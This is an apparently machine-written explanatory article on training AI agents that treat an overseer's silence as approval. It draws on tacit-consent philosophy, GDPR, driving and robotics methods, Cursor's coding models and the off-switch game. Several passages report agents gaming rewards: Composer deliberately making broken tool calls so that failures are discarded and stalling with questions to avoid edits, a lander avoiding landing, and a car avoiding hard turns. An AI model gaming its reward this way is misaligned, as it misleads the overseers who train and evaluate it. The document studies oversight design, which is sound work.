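# Silence as consent: training AI on the assumption that uncorrected behaviour was acceptable

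## What does it mean to treat an overseer's silence as approval?

Many methods for training an AI system rely on a person who watches it work and steps in when it goes wrong. The designers of the training software must decide how to interpret the times when the person does nothing. They often assume that any behaviour the person did not correct was acceptable. This saves a lot of labour, because nobody has to grade each thing the system does, but the assumption fails when the person was looking elsewhere, had stopped checking, or reacted too late.

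Suppose an engineer sits behind the wheel of a car that is learning to drive itself. In ten minutes she takes the wheel twice, for about ten seconds each time, once when the car drifts towards a parked van and once when it brakes late for a junction. The software stores those twenty seconds as corrections and labels the other nine minutes and forty seconds as acceptable driving. If the car makes ten decisions a second, about 5,800 of them are labelled acceptable without the engineer having said so. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) built a training method on the principle that an expert's non-intervention provides information, just as an intervention does, and tested it on real and simulated driving.

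### The basic vocabulary

The *agent* is the AI system that someone is watching and training, such as a robot, a car or a language model that takes actions. Most research on training agents uses the same few terms, which Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) lay out in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. A *state* is the situation as far as it bears on the agent's decision. For a car, that means its speed, its position and whatever is around it. An *action* is what the agent does next. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, usually a probability for each possible action. A *reward* is a number that scores the result of an action, and training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. A *value estimate*, written Q, scores an action in a given state, counting both the immediate reward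 and the reward expected later.

A video game's score can serve as the reward for training an AI, but driving considerately and tidying a kitchen the way its owners like it have no such score. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that writing down a valid reward for a real-world problem is often as hard as solving the problem. Their alternative is to estimate the reward from what people communicate to the agent.

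The *overseer* is the person who watches the agent and can correct or stop it. An *intervention* is any act by which the overseer stops, overrides, rejects or corrects the agent. *Silence* means that the overseer neither intervenes nor comments while the agent acts.

Zhang and colleagues describe one arrangement in which a trainer watches the agent and gives a verdict on each action in each state. A silent overseer gives no verdict. The *silence-as-approval assumption* is the rule that a missing verdict counts as "acceptable".

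Metz and colleagues report a common distinction between explicit and implicit feedback. People give explicit feedback consciously, in a form the software can use directly. Implicit feedback needs interpreting first, such as a facial expression or a remark not aimed at the agent. Silence, if it is feedback at all, is implicit, but it fits the category poorly. A frown is different from a smile, but a log of a driver's silence doesn't show whether the driver was attentive or asleep.

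### Silences, and clicks that amount to silence

Silence takes a different form in each setting. A safety driver does not take over. A worker beside an industrial robot arm does not press the emergency stop. A programmer accepts suggested code without changing it. A person chatting with a language model reads the answer and does not complain.

The differences between these cases matter. The programmer can study the code for as long as she likes, while the driver may have only a second before a bad manoeuvre is over. The worker can object only by stopping the machine, which is a drastic response to a clumsy grip. The person in the chat may not know that anyone could take the lack of a complaint as approval.

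Clicking "approve" can be as weak a sign as silence that a user has judged an action acceptable. Coding agents, which are language models that write software and run commands on a user's machine, often ask permission before they run a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains. Even when the command is clear, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an experiment in which human review caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A click does show that somebody was at the keyboard, which silence cannot.

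*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users more often switched on automatic approval instead of clicking to approve each action, and also interrupted the agent more often. Like the engineer in the car, they stay silent for long periods between interventions. This may well be better oversight than a novice's string of approvals, since people who interrupt are presumably watching. Whether approval is explicit is therefore a poor guide to how much thought went into it.

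### When saying nothing counts as agreeing

Philosophers and lawyers have worked on a related question for much longer. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people tacitly consent to a government by owning land in its territory, lodging there, or merely travelling on its highways. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, rejects this argument and sets out the conditions for genuine tacit consent. The discussion revises his 1976 article "Tacit Consent and Political Obligation".

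The central example is a board meeting. The chairman announces that the next meeting will be on Tuesday at 8:00 instead of the usual Thursday, that attendance will be mandatory, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. According to Simmons the members have consented, just as if they had shouted "aye", provided that five conditions hold:

1. It is perfectly clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person is aware of this (and so, among other things, awake).
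2. There is a definite and reasonable period for objections, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the person who objects.

The first three conditions exclude silence that comes from a misunderstanding about what is going on, what the procedure is, or how long one has to object. The other two exclude the silence of people who would object if they reasonably could. The fourth condition would fail if the board's traditions required dissenters to turn a perfect back handspring, and the fifth would fail if objecting led to dismissal and imprisonment. A member who keeps quiet out of ordinary awkwardness, such as nervousness about the chairman or fear of losing a lift to the station, has still consented.

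Locke's travellers fail nearly all these tests, since nobody has asked them anything and most aren't thinking of consenting to anything. Simmons quotes the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who asked why Locke stressed consent so much "if it is to include everything we do". One could ask the same about treating every second that a car goes uncorrected as a point in its favour.

European data protection law is stricter than Simmons. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) begins with explanatory paragraphs called recitals. Recital 32 calls for "a clear affirmative act" by which a person gives free, specific, informed and unambiguous agreement to the use of their personal data. Silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity therefore should not count as consent. Recital 42 puts the burden of proof on whoever relies on the consent, and adds that consent is not free if a person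 cannot refuse without detriment.

The difference in setting probably explains much of the difference in strictness. A chairman can see whether board members are paying attention. A website operator cannot see whether visitors are, and often benefits when they leave the default unchanged. Training software is closer to the website than to the boardroom, because the log of a drive records when the engineer took the wheel but not where she was looking, unless somebody has installed a camera. Her silence is also much less specific than the board's, since it is treated as an answer to 5,800 questions instead of one.

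Still, the GDPR's solution is hard to apply here. Under Recital 32, an electronic request for consent should also not be unnecessarily disruptive, and asking the engineer for approval ten times a second would make the drive impossible.

### Consent is not yet approval

Simmons distinguishes consent as an act, which can create obligations, from "consent" as an attitude of approval, which cannot. If the chair proposes an early meeting on Tuesday and asks for objections, a board member who hates early meetings but stays silent has still consented to it.

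For the learning car, the priorities are reversed. The designers want to know what the engineer thought of the driving, not to hold her to a bargain, and her silence is useful to them only as evidence of her opinion. They need something like what Simmons classes as merely *implying* consent, which gives grounds for concluding that a person would have said yes if asked.

This matters when an overseer isn't paying attention. In *Unintentional Consent*, Terence Rajivan Edward changes the boardroom example so that one member is daydreaming when the chairman asks for objections. Simmons holds that nobody can consent unintentionally, so the daydreamer has not consented. Edward replies that perhaps he has, because he was capable of listening and is responsible for not doing so. Members might even have agreed, on joining the board, that silence would count as consent whatever they intended.

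On both philosophers' views, the daydreamer's silence is no evidence of what he thinks of the new time, whichever of them is right about whether he must turn up on Tuesday. Similarly, a company could write into a safety driver's contract that uncorrected driving counts as approved. That might settle who is to blame for a crash, but it would not correct any wrong labels in the training data.

### Five conditions for an overseer

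Simmons's conditions are still useful for training, because each of them removes a rival explanation of the silence. Combined with the GDPR's demand that consent be informed, and restated for oversight, they come to this. Silence is good evidence of approval to the extent that the overseer

- saw the behaviour,
- understood it,
- had time to object,
- could object at reasonable cost, and
- knew how silence would be read.

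The first condition fails most obviously under *selective monitoring*, when the overseer watches only some of the agent's behaviour, by choice or for lack of time. If a reviewer looks at one recorded drive in twenty, the other nineteen will show no corrections, however the car drove. Inattention is harder to notice, because the overseer is in her seat and facing forward. If the engineer was distracted during the fourth minute, when the car passed too close to a cyclist, that minute will look the same in the log as the well-driven minutes on either side of it.

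*Automation complacency* is reduced checking of an automated system because it usually works. It makes overseers less likely to see a mistake and less likely to understand what they do see. An engineer who has watched the car handle the same junction forty times will only glance at the forty-first, and may see it turn without realising that it failed to give way. Unlike a wandering mind, complacency depends on the agent's record. As the car improves, the engineer has less to correct and also checks less. Both make silence more common, and a log of interventions doesn't show how much each contributes. Understanding can also fail when the overseer is paying attention, as the user who approved setup.py may have read the whole request without understanding what it would do.

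*Reaction delay*, the time between the start of bad behaviour and the overseer's intervention, breaks the third condition even when the overseer is doing the job well. By the time the engineer grabbed the wheel to avoid the van, the car had perhaps been drifting for a second. Software that takes silence as approval would record ten acceptable decisions in that second, although the correction that followed shows they were not acceptable. Where the harm is instantaneous, as when a coding agent deletes a folder, an overseer who is only watching has no time to object.

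A training method has to set a stricter limit than Simmons does on how burdensome objecting can be. Silence can still be consent when objecting takes a little effort, but it is weaker evidence of approval, because people will keep minor objections to themselves. Taking the wheel of a self-driving car is tiring and may jolt a passenger. Stopping a coding agent halfway through a task can throw away an hour's work. Silence under these conditions shows that the behaviour was not bad enough to be worth the trouble of objecting, which is true of a good deal of mediocre behaviour.

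The last condition resembles one in the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of consent. As Edward reports it, Raz holds that people consent through behaviour that they believe will change another person's normative situation (roughly, what that person has a right or a duty to do), and that they believe observers will recognise as doing so. A safety driver told to prevent collisions has no such beliefs about letting harsh braking pass. She lets it pass because correcting it is not her job, but the software records it as good driving.

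Each of the five conditions can hold partly, or for only some minutes of a drive. Metz and colleagues allow for this by making every piece of feedback depend on the state of the person who gave it, including their knowledge and exhaustion. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads Locke's tacit consent as a reasonable but rebuttable presumption of actual consent, which offers a legal approach to the same uncertainty. Applied to the car, the 5,800 silent decisions would keep the label "acceptable" until there was reason to withdraw it, such as a recording of the engineer looking out of the side window during minute four.

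## How do training methods turn silence into a signal?

The engineer's ten-minute drive gives the training software 200 decisions that she made herself and 5,800 of the car's that she didn't correct. The designers can discard the 5,800, mark each one as good, or assign each one a number as its reward and let the training algorithm estimate its value. They can also show her each action before the car takes it and give her a moment to cancel it. Researchers have built and tested all four methods.

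### Distance driven without a takeover

An early experiment on a real car rewarded the agent directly for silence. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to teach a small electric car to stay in its lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road. A neural network chose the steering and speed from a single camera image. The reward at each moment was the car's forward speed, and the episode ended as soon as the safety driver took control. The total reward for an episode therefore reflected how far the car drove without a takeover. A takeover carried no separate penalty, but the car could receive no more reward until the next episode.

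The best version worked from a compressed version of each camera image and drove the whole route without a takeover after 15 minutes of training over 11 episodes. A version that worked from the raw pixels trained for 37 minutes over 35 episodes and still needed one takeover when tested. For comparison, a car that drove straight ahead at a constant speed needed one every 22.7 metres.

Sometimes the safety driver took over because another driver wanted to use the road, not because the car had driven badly. The team gave the safety driver an "undo" command for these cases, which deleted the episode and restored the model to its earlier state. The command worked only on whole episodes, so a driver who had let pass a stretch she disliked had to discard the entire episode to take back the reward for that stretch.

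Kendall and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the reward. As the car improves, takeovers become rare and the training signal gets weaker. The car may also learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right across oncoming traffic in the UK. An agent can therefore keep the driver silent by attempting less as well as by driving well.

### Copying only the corrections

Other researchers leave the silent stretches out of training. They start from *behavioural cloning*, in which software records a person doing a task and trains the agent to copy them. The agent makes small errors that carry it into states the person never reached, where it has nothing to copy. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") addresses this by letting the agent act some of the time and asking a person for the right action in every state that comes up. This is awkward for the person, who, when the task is driving,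 may be turning a steering wheel that has no effect on the car.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018; "HG" stands for "human-gated") instead lets the person decide when to take over. The agent drives until the overseer judges that it has entered an unsafe state. She then takes control, steers back to safety, and hands control back. The software adds her actions during the takeover, and what the agent observed at the time, to its training data and retrains the agent to copy her actions. It records nothing to copy while the agent is driving, so from the ten-minute drive it would keep the 200 corrected decisions and drop the other 5,800.

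In the test task, a car had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Kelly and colleagues first cloned a policy from 10,000 actions by a human driver, then refined it in five rounds of up to 2,000 more actions each. They did this in simulation and in a real car, with simulated obstacles that only the person teaching it could see. In the real car, the HG-DAgger agent never collided or left the road. The DAgger agent collided once and left the road once, and the agent trained by cloning alone collided once and left the road six times. The researchers caution that they had too little driving data for these differences to be strong statistical evidence.

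HG-DAgger makes some use of the timing of takeovers. The agent is a group of neural networks, and the spread of their outputs measures its uncertainty. The software records this uncertainty at each takeover and averages the last quarter of the values to get a threshold. In simulation, the trained agent had about one-twelfth as many collisions per metre when it started in a state below the threshold as when it started above it. So the point at which a person stops being silent contains information about danger. Kelly and colleagues used this information to assess the agent after training, but not to train it.

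Discarding the silent stretches avoids mislabelling them, but an inattentive overseer still harms the training, because the agent never gets a correction for a swerve she misses. Kelly and colleagues note that their method doesn't suit tasks where the person cannot quickly recognise danger and react to it.

### Labelling the silence as good

Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) uses the discarded stretches. Spencer and colleagues first published it in 2020, and Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues gave a fuller account in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021). They reason that an agent can learn the best action in every state only if somebody tells it each one, which is exhausting for that person. If the agent's actions only need to be good enough, it only has to learn where they stop being so, and the overseer marks that boundary each time she steps in.

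EIL assumes that the overseer has in mind a set G of combinations of state and action that are good enough. While the agent stays inside G, she does nothing, even if she would have driven differently. As soon as it leaves G, she takes over and brings it back. Her silence therefore always counts as approval, and the rest of EIL follows from this assumption.

After each drive, the software sorts the decisions into three groups:

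- **Good enough:** the agent's decisions up to shortly before the takeover. If there was no takeover, this is the whole drive.
- **Bad:** the agent's last few decisions before the takeover. The designers choose how many, and they can add the first moments of the overseer's own driving, when the car may still be in a bad position.
- **Corrected:** all the decisions that the overseer made while she had control.

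Suppose the designers count the last 15 decisions before each takeover as bad. The engineer took over twice, so 30 decisions count as bad, 200 as corrected, and the other 5,770 as good enough.

The agent scores each possible action a in state s with a function Q(s, a) and takes the action with the lowest score. Q is therefore a cost here, so low is good, unlike the value estimate introduced earlier. It does not predict future reward either. It is only a score, which the training software shapes until it satisfies three constraints:

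- for good-enough decisions, Q(s, a) ≤ B
- for bad decisions, Q(s, a) > B
- for corrected decisions, Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′

B is a fixed cut-off, which Spencer and colleagues set to 0. Silent decisions are constrained much less than corrected ones. If the overseer steered left, steering left must score best of all the available actions. If she let the agent steer left, the score for steering left only has to be on the acceptable side of the cut-off, and another action may score better.

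No scoring function is likely to satisfy thousands of constraints at once, and counting how many it breaks would give the software a poor guide to improving it. EIL instead measures how badly each constraint fails, using *hinge losses*, which are zero when the constraint holds and grow in proportion to the violation:

- good enough: max(0, Q(s, a) − B)
- bad: max(0, B − Q(s, a))
- corrected: the sum over all other actions a′ of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′))

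With B = 0, a silent decision that scores −0.4 costs nothing, while one that scores 0.3 adds 0.3 to the loss. For a decision just before a takeover it is the other way round: a score of 0.3 costs nothing and a score of −0.4 adds 0.4. If the overseer's chosen action scores 0.2 and the two alternatives score 0.5 and 0.1, only the alternative at 0.1 beats it, and the loss is 0.1. (Written like this the losses have a loophole, since a function that scores every action exactly B brings all of them to zero. A practical version would want a small margin between good and bad.)

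The total loss is the good-enough and bad terms plus λ times the corrected term, where λ sets how much copying counts relative to staying in bounds. Spencer and colleagues used λ = 1. Training then goes round a loop:

1. The current policy drives, and the overseer takes over when she sees fit.
2. The software sorts the new decisions into the three groups and adds them to those from all earlier rounds.
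3. It finds the scoring function with the lowest total loss on everything collected so far.
4. The new policy drives the next round.

After the last round, the designers choose the policy that does best on a validation test. Keeping the old data matters because each policy gets into different situations, and the combined data gradually cover those that the agent's own driving leads to.

Spencer and colleagues prove that at least one policy from the loop will have an expected loss of at most ε + γ on the states it visits itself. Here ε is the average loss of the best single scoring function chosen with hindsight, and γ is the average regret, meaning how much worse the sequence of policies did than that function. Under suitable conditions, γ shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. The result also holds for the good-enough and bad terms alone, so an agent could in principle learn from just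 an emergency stop button. But the loss measures agreement with the labels. If the overseer missed a stretch of bad behaviour, the theorem still guarantees a policy that agrees with all the labels, including the wrong ones, nearly as well as possible.

### Recovery without avoidance

HG-DAgger uses only the term of this loss that comes from corrections. Spencer and colleagues argue that it can therefore teach an agent to recover from bad situations without teaching it to avoid them.

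The paper illustrates this with a small example. An agent can go left or right at a starting point. If it goes left, it reaches a second choice, where the overseer always takes over and demonstrates going left again. If it goes right at the start, she never intervenes. A policy that goes left at both points has a copying loss of zero because it matches her only correction, even though she has to take over every time it runs. A policy that goes right at the start also has a copying loss of zero, because it never reaches the point where she gave the correction. Training on corrections alone therefore can't distinguish the two policies. EIL can, because it gives the policy that goes left a loss of 2 for entering bad states and the policy that goes right a loss of zero.

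A learner driver taught this way could become excellent at steering out of skids without ever learning to slow down before the bend. The example proves only that this can happen. In practice, HG-DAgger agents start from a cloned policy that already drives reasonably well, and the demonstrations of ordinary driving used to train it can supply some of what the corrections leave out.

### What the robot car learned

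Spencer and colleagues compared the methods on a one-tenth-scale model car. At each step, the car picked one of 64 short manoeuvres. They counted the last 15 decisions before a takeover as bad, to match how far ahead the car planned. The person overseeing the car had instructions to intervene as consistently as possible to prevent collisions and jerky steering. The table shows how much data each method needed before the car could reliably turn right without a collision, and how the car drove after 24 rounds of training.

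| Method | Samples of human driving | Total samples | Jerkiness | Mean distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | more than 1,680 | more than 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

The cloned policy never managed the turn reliably, so its smooth steering matters little. The result between the other two methods is less one-sided than the argument about recovery would suggest. HG-DAgger reached collision-free driving with 28% less human driving than EIL and half as much driving overall. EIL gained smoothness from the silent stretches. Its jerkiness was 0.0135, compared with 0.0217 for HG-DAgger and 0.0114 for the human driver. The HG-DAgger car weaved because most of its training data came from moments when a person was steering it sharply away from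 a wall. The EIL car also had hundreds of examples of uneventful driving marked as acceptable.

That is a real benefit, but it was measured on one corner, with an overseer trained to be consistent. In simulation, EIL reached a lower error than HG-DAgger for the same amount of data, whether the researchers counted only the overseer's samples or all of them. But the simulated overseer was a program that scored every action of the agent and took over whenever the cost passed a set threshold, so its silence always meant the action was acceptable, as EIL assumes.

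Because the overseer was a program, Spencer and colleagues could vary how strict it was. They tested five intervention thresholds, from very strict to very lenient, and measured the agent's error after 200 time steps. A setting in between worked best. The strict overseer took over so often that the agent saw few of the situations its own mistakes would have led to, and the overseer did far more of the driving. The lenient one hardly ever stepped in, so the agent got neither corrections nor demonstrations and failed to learn. More silence may mean only that the overseer's standard is too lenient, so it isn't a sign that training is going well, even when the overseer never misses anything.

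A further experiment used a simulated racing game and an inconsistent overseer, a neural network that often gave very different scores to states that looked alike. Some bad states were labelled "good enough", and some good states were labelled "bad". EIL and HG-DAgger both learned faster than DAgger at first, but their performance levelled off. Spencer and colleagues think that a novice human overseer would have a similar effect.

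HG-DAgger also stopped improving, although it doesn't use silence as a training signal, so mislabelled silence can't be the whole explanation. An overseer who intervenes erratically also provides patchy corrections, and this overseer was not a perfect driver. Still, with both methods, collecting more data of the same kind did not help, which is a worse problem than slow learning.

### Zero for silence, minus one for an intervention

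EIL and HG-DAgger both copy what the overseer does after taking over, and people are often better at noticing a mistake than at correcting it. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash has done the right thing, but an agent that copies her learns to brake at the last moment, when it should have slowed down much earlier. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, use her decision to intervene and don't require her driving to be any good. (RLIF stands for "reinforcement learning via intervention feedback".)

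Their rule gives a reward of 0 to a step at which the overseer does not intervene. When she does intervene, the step just before it gets −1. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for the policy that leads to the fewest interventions, weighting sooner ones more heavily.

RLIF differs from EIL mainly in how it assigns blame to earlier decisions. In EIL the designers set a cutoff, so that decisions up to 15 steps before a takeover count as bad and earlier ones count as good enough. RLIF's algorithm estimates the future reward that follows from each action, discounting rewards slightly for each step of delay. If the discount is 1% per step, an action ten steps before the penalised one gets a value of about −0.90, and one a hundred steps before it gets about −0.37, assuming no other interventions. An uncorrected decision can therefore score poorly because it tends to lead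 to a takeover. Over many drives, the algorithm can also learn that some of those earlier decisions were harmless, because no takeover followed them on other occasions.

The reward of 0 is the most the agent can get at any step, so it is no more neutral than a label of "good". In their mathematical analysis, Luo and colleagues instead use a reward of 1 for each step without an intervention and 0 for a step with one, and note that adding a constant does not change the result. Either way, a superb manoeuvre and a barely tolerable one get the same reward if the overseer lets both pass. An agent can exploit this. In an example from *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), a simulated lander trained by RLIF avoided the ground instead of landing.

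Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on simulated robots with programmed overseers. Each overseer had a policy for acting when it took over and a separate judge for deciding when to do so. If the judge rated the overseer's intended action better than the agent's by some margin, the overseer intervened with a probability of, for example, 95%. Otherwise it intervened 5% of the time. An overseer could therefore have good judgement but poor skill. On a task with a one-legged hopping robot, where a good reference policy scores 100, one overseer scored only about 15 on its own. The HG-DAgger agent that copied this overseer scored 25, and the RLIF agent scored 108. With a two-legged walker and an overseer that scored about 20, the HG-DAgger agent scored 12 and the RLIF agent scored 103.

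These large gaps depend on how good the judge is. When Luo and colleagues used worse judges, the agents did worse too. They also tried overseers that intervened at random, so that silence carried no information about the agent's behaviour. Average scores fell from 78 to 35 on a task in which a robot hand rotates a pen, but only from 109 to 91 on the hopping task. The agents presumably owed their remaining performance to other data, since they started with some recorded behaviour and could also learn from what the overseer did after taking over. A good final score therefore doesn't prove that an agent learned much from when the overseer intervened and when it stayed silent.

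With a real person overseeing a real robot arm, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It succeeded every time after six rounds of training, or about 20 minutes including resets. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success after seven rounds. A reward for an unfolded cloth would be hard to write, but a person can easily see when the robot is going wrong.

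### Objecting before the action happens

In all the methods so far, the overseer reacts to something already under way. *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Senft, Baxter and colleagues, 2017) describes a method called SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies), which lets her object beforehand. The robot shows what it is about to do by looking at the object or place involved, then waits two seconds. She can click on something else to choose a different action, or do nothing and let the robot go ahead.

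The rewards are fixed:

- an action that the teacher lets through gets 0.25
- an action that she chooses herself gets 0.5
- the action that she replaced gets nothing

Silence counts as approval, with half the weight of a direct command. A rejected proposal gets no penalty, and the robot drops it because the teacher's alternative now has a higher score.

Senft and colleagues tested this with 40 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each person tried to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake in six steps, from putting the bowl on the table to putting the tray in the oven. They did this three times with SPARC and three times with an older method, in which the teacher watches each action and then scores it with a slider. With SPARC, 79 of the 120 sessions produced a robot that could bake the cake. With the slider, only 12.5% of the participants ever produced one. Participants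 also found SPARC less work, and 38 of the 40 preferred it.

People using the slider often failed to reward correct actions, and Senft and colleagues think this inconsistency stopped the robot from learning. This is a strong practical argument for treating silence as approval, because people get tired of praising every correct action, and the alternative to a doubtful signal may be no signal at all. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of silence. SPARC users could also dictate any action, while slider users could only hint, and about half of the participants mentioned this sort of control when explaining their preference.

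SPARC also comes closer than the other methods to Simmons's boardroom. The robot announces its proposal, there is a definite period for objections, and objecting takes one click. The participants had also read a sheet explaining the system. But SPARC doesn't solve the problem of the daydreamer. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that if the teacher lets a wrong action through because she was distracted or didn't respond in time, the robot gets rewarded for it and she will have to correct it later. Because the robot always proposes the action with the highest score, an action that has slipped through once is more likely to come up again, and each further lapse adds to its score. In some sessions the robot got stuck in loops of actions that cancelled each other out until the teacher stepped in.

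Pausing for two seconds before each action suits agents that take few actions and can delay them. It works for baking a cake but not for driving.

### Code completion, where silence means no

Software that suggests code as a programmer types can also wait for this kind of feedback, which a very large number of people give every day. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, has a model called Tab that predicts the programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reports that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day and explains how the company trains it on what users accept.

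They illustrate the reward with simple numbers. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user will accept, then the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, so the model should show it. One with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so the model should withhold it. The designers can set a different cut-off c by making the reward 1 − c for acceptance and −c for rejection. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on jumps to other parts of the code.

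Cursor releases an updated model to users, collects their responses, and has the data ready for the next training step within one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers who worked as before would have accepted about the same number of suggestions in total.

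Here silence counts against the agent. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source coding assistant that reports a suggestion as not accepted if the user makes some other edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds. As with consent under the GDPR, only a clear affirmative act counts as acceptance. Inattention still causes errors, but whereas a distracted safety driver lets bad driving be recorded as good, a programmer who leaves to get coffee causes a good suggestion to be recorded as bad, and the model learns to offer a little less.

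Designers can use this rule because a suggestion does nothing until somebody accepts it. A car can't wait for the engineer to press a key before it steers. Coding agents are becoming more like the car, since they edit files and run commands themselves, and the user often looks at the result only afterwards.

Cursor has extended its training to an agent of this kind, called Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company turns users' responses into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. The paper does not give the reward values, but it reports that in a live comparison of versions, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often. On both measures, the absence of a reaction again counts as a good sign, but a user who has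 not noticed a faulty edit will also leave it in the code and not complain.

The company also found that when an agent is trained on rewards, discarding examples can affect what it learns. At first the company discarded every example in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, for instance with a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example could never earn a bad reward. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. HG-DAgger doesn't have this problem because it trains the agent to copy corrections rather than collect reward.

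Another problem was closer to the car that never turns right. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. It began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Some were no doubt useful, but the reward never made it better to stop asking and start editing, and the share of responses that contained edits fell. The team noticed because they were tracking how often Composer edited code, and they changed the reward.

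## What would silence show if the overseer missed nothing?

Suppose the engineer in the learning car never looks away, understands everything she sees and can take over the moment something goes wrong. Each of her 5,800 silences is then a decision not to intervene. These decisions contain information about what she wants, but they still don't show that the car drove well.

### Doing nothing as a choice

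Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human behaviour around a robot as a choice from a set of options. Sometimes the options are explicit, as when a researcher shows someone two robot movements and asks which is better. Sometimes they are implicit: a person who switches a robot off could have left it running. The person doesn't always choose the best option, but better options are more likely:

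P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here c is the option she chooses, and the sum runs over every option c′ she had. The reward r(c) is how good the resulting robot behaviour is by her own standards. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost always picks the best.

With an off switch, she can press it or do nothing. Jeon and colleagues equate pressing it with the robot staying where it is for the rest of the task, and doing nothing with the robot carrying on as planned. The probability of silence is then

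P(silence) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(continue) − r(stop))))

Suppose the car is about to pass a parked van with half a metre to spare. The software assigns equal probability to the engineer being relaxed about narrow gaps and being wary of them. Carrying on is worth 2 to a relaxed engineer and −1 to a wary one, stopping is worth 0 to either, and β is 1. A relaxed engineer would stay silent with probability 0.88 and a wary one with probability 0.27. If the engineer stays silent, the probability that she is relaxed rises from 50% to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or 77%.

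The strength of silence as evidence depends on what else the engineer could have done. Suppose she can also nudge the wheel to widen the gap, which is worth 2 to a relaxed engineer and 1 to a wary one. Her silence now makes it 84% likely that she is relaxed, because a wary engineer would have had a better way to object. Jeon and colleagues warn that software may learn the wrong reward if its model of the available options is wrong. If the engineer has only a stop button but the software's model includes the nudge, it will calculate an 84% chance that she is relaxed when the evidence supports 77%.

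### Good news about the plan

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks at the same decision from the agent's side. The agent has a plan worth U to a human. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the human can switch it off, which is worth 0, or let it go ahead. The agent's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know U. The human knows U and, if she is rational, lets the plan go ahead whenever U is at least 0.

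Suppose the agent thinks the plan's value, U, is equally likely to be 10, 1 or −6. Acting at once is worth 1.67 on average. Waiting is worth 3.67, because the human will block the plan if it is worth −6. If she lets it go ahead, the plan's expected value rises to 5.5, so her silence is evidence in the plan's favour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative, so the agent has no reason to disable its off switch.

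Even if the overseer missed nothing, her silence would show only that the value of the agent's plan isn't negative. The agent still couldn't tell whether the plan was worth 10 or 1, and it would learn nothing about a plan worth 20 that it never proposed.

The result also requires the human to know what the plan is worth, which takes more than watching closely. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an assistant has some code for deleting a person's files. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

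| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, since running the code would be worth −1 to her on average. A person with version 2.0 should agree, since it would be worth +2. Suppose the assistant holds code for 1.0 and the person lets it run. The assistant can infer from her silence that she has version 2.0 and that the code will fail, even though she is perfectly rational and has seen everything on her screen. They do better if the assistant runs code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for 2.0, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that this problem disappears if the person can observe everything the assistant observes. The assistant can then always wait for her decision without losing anything.

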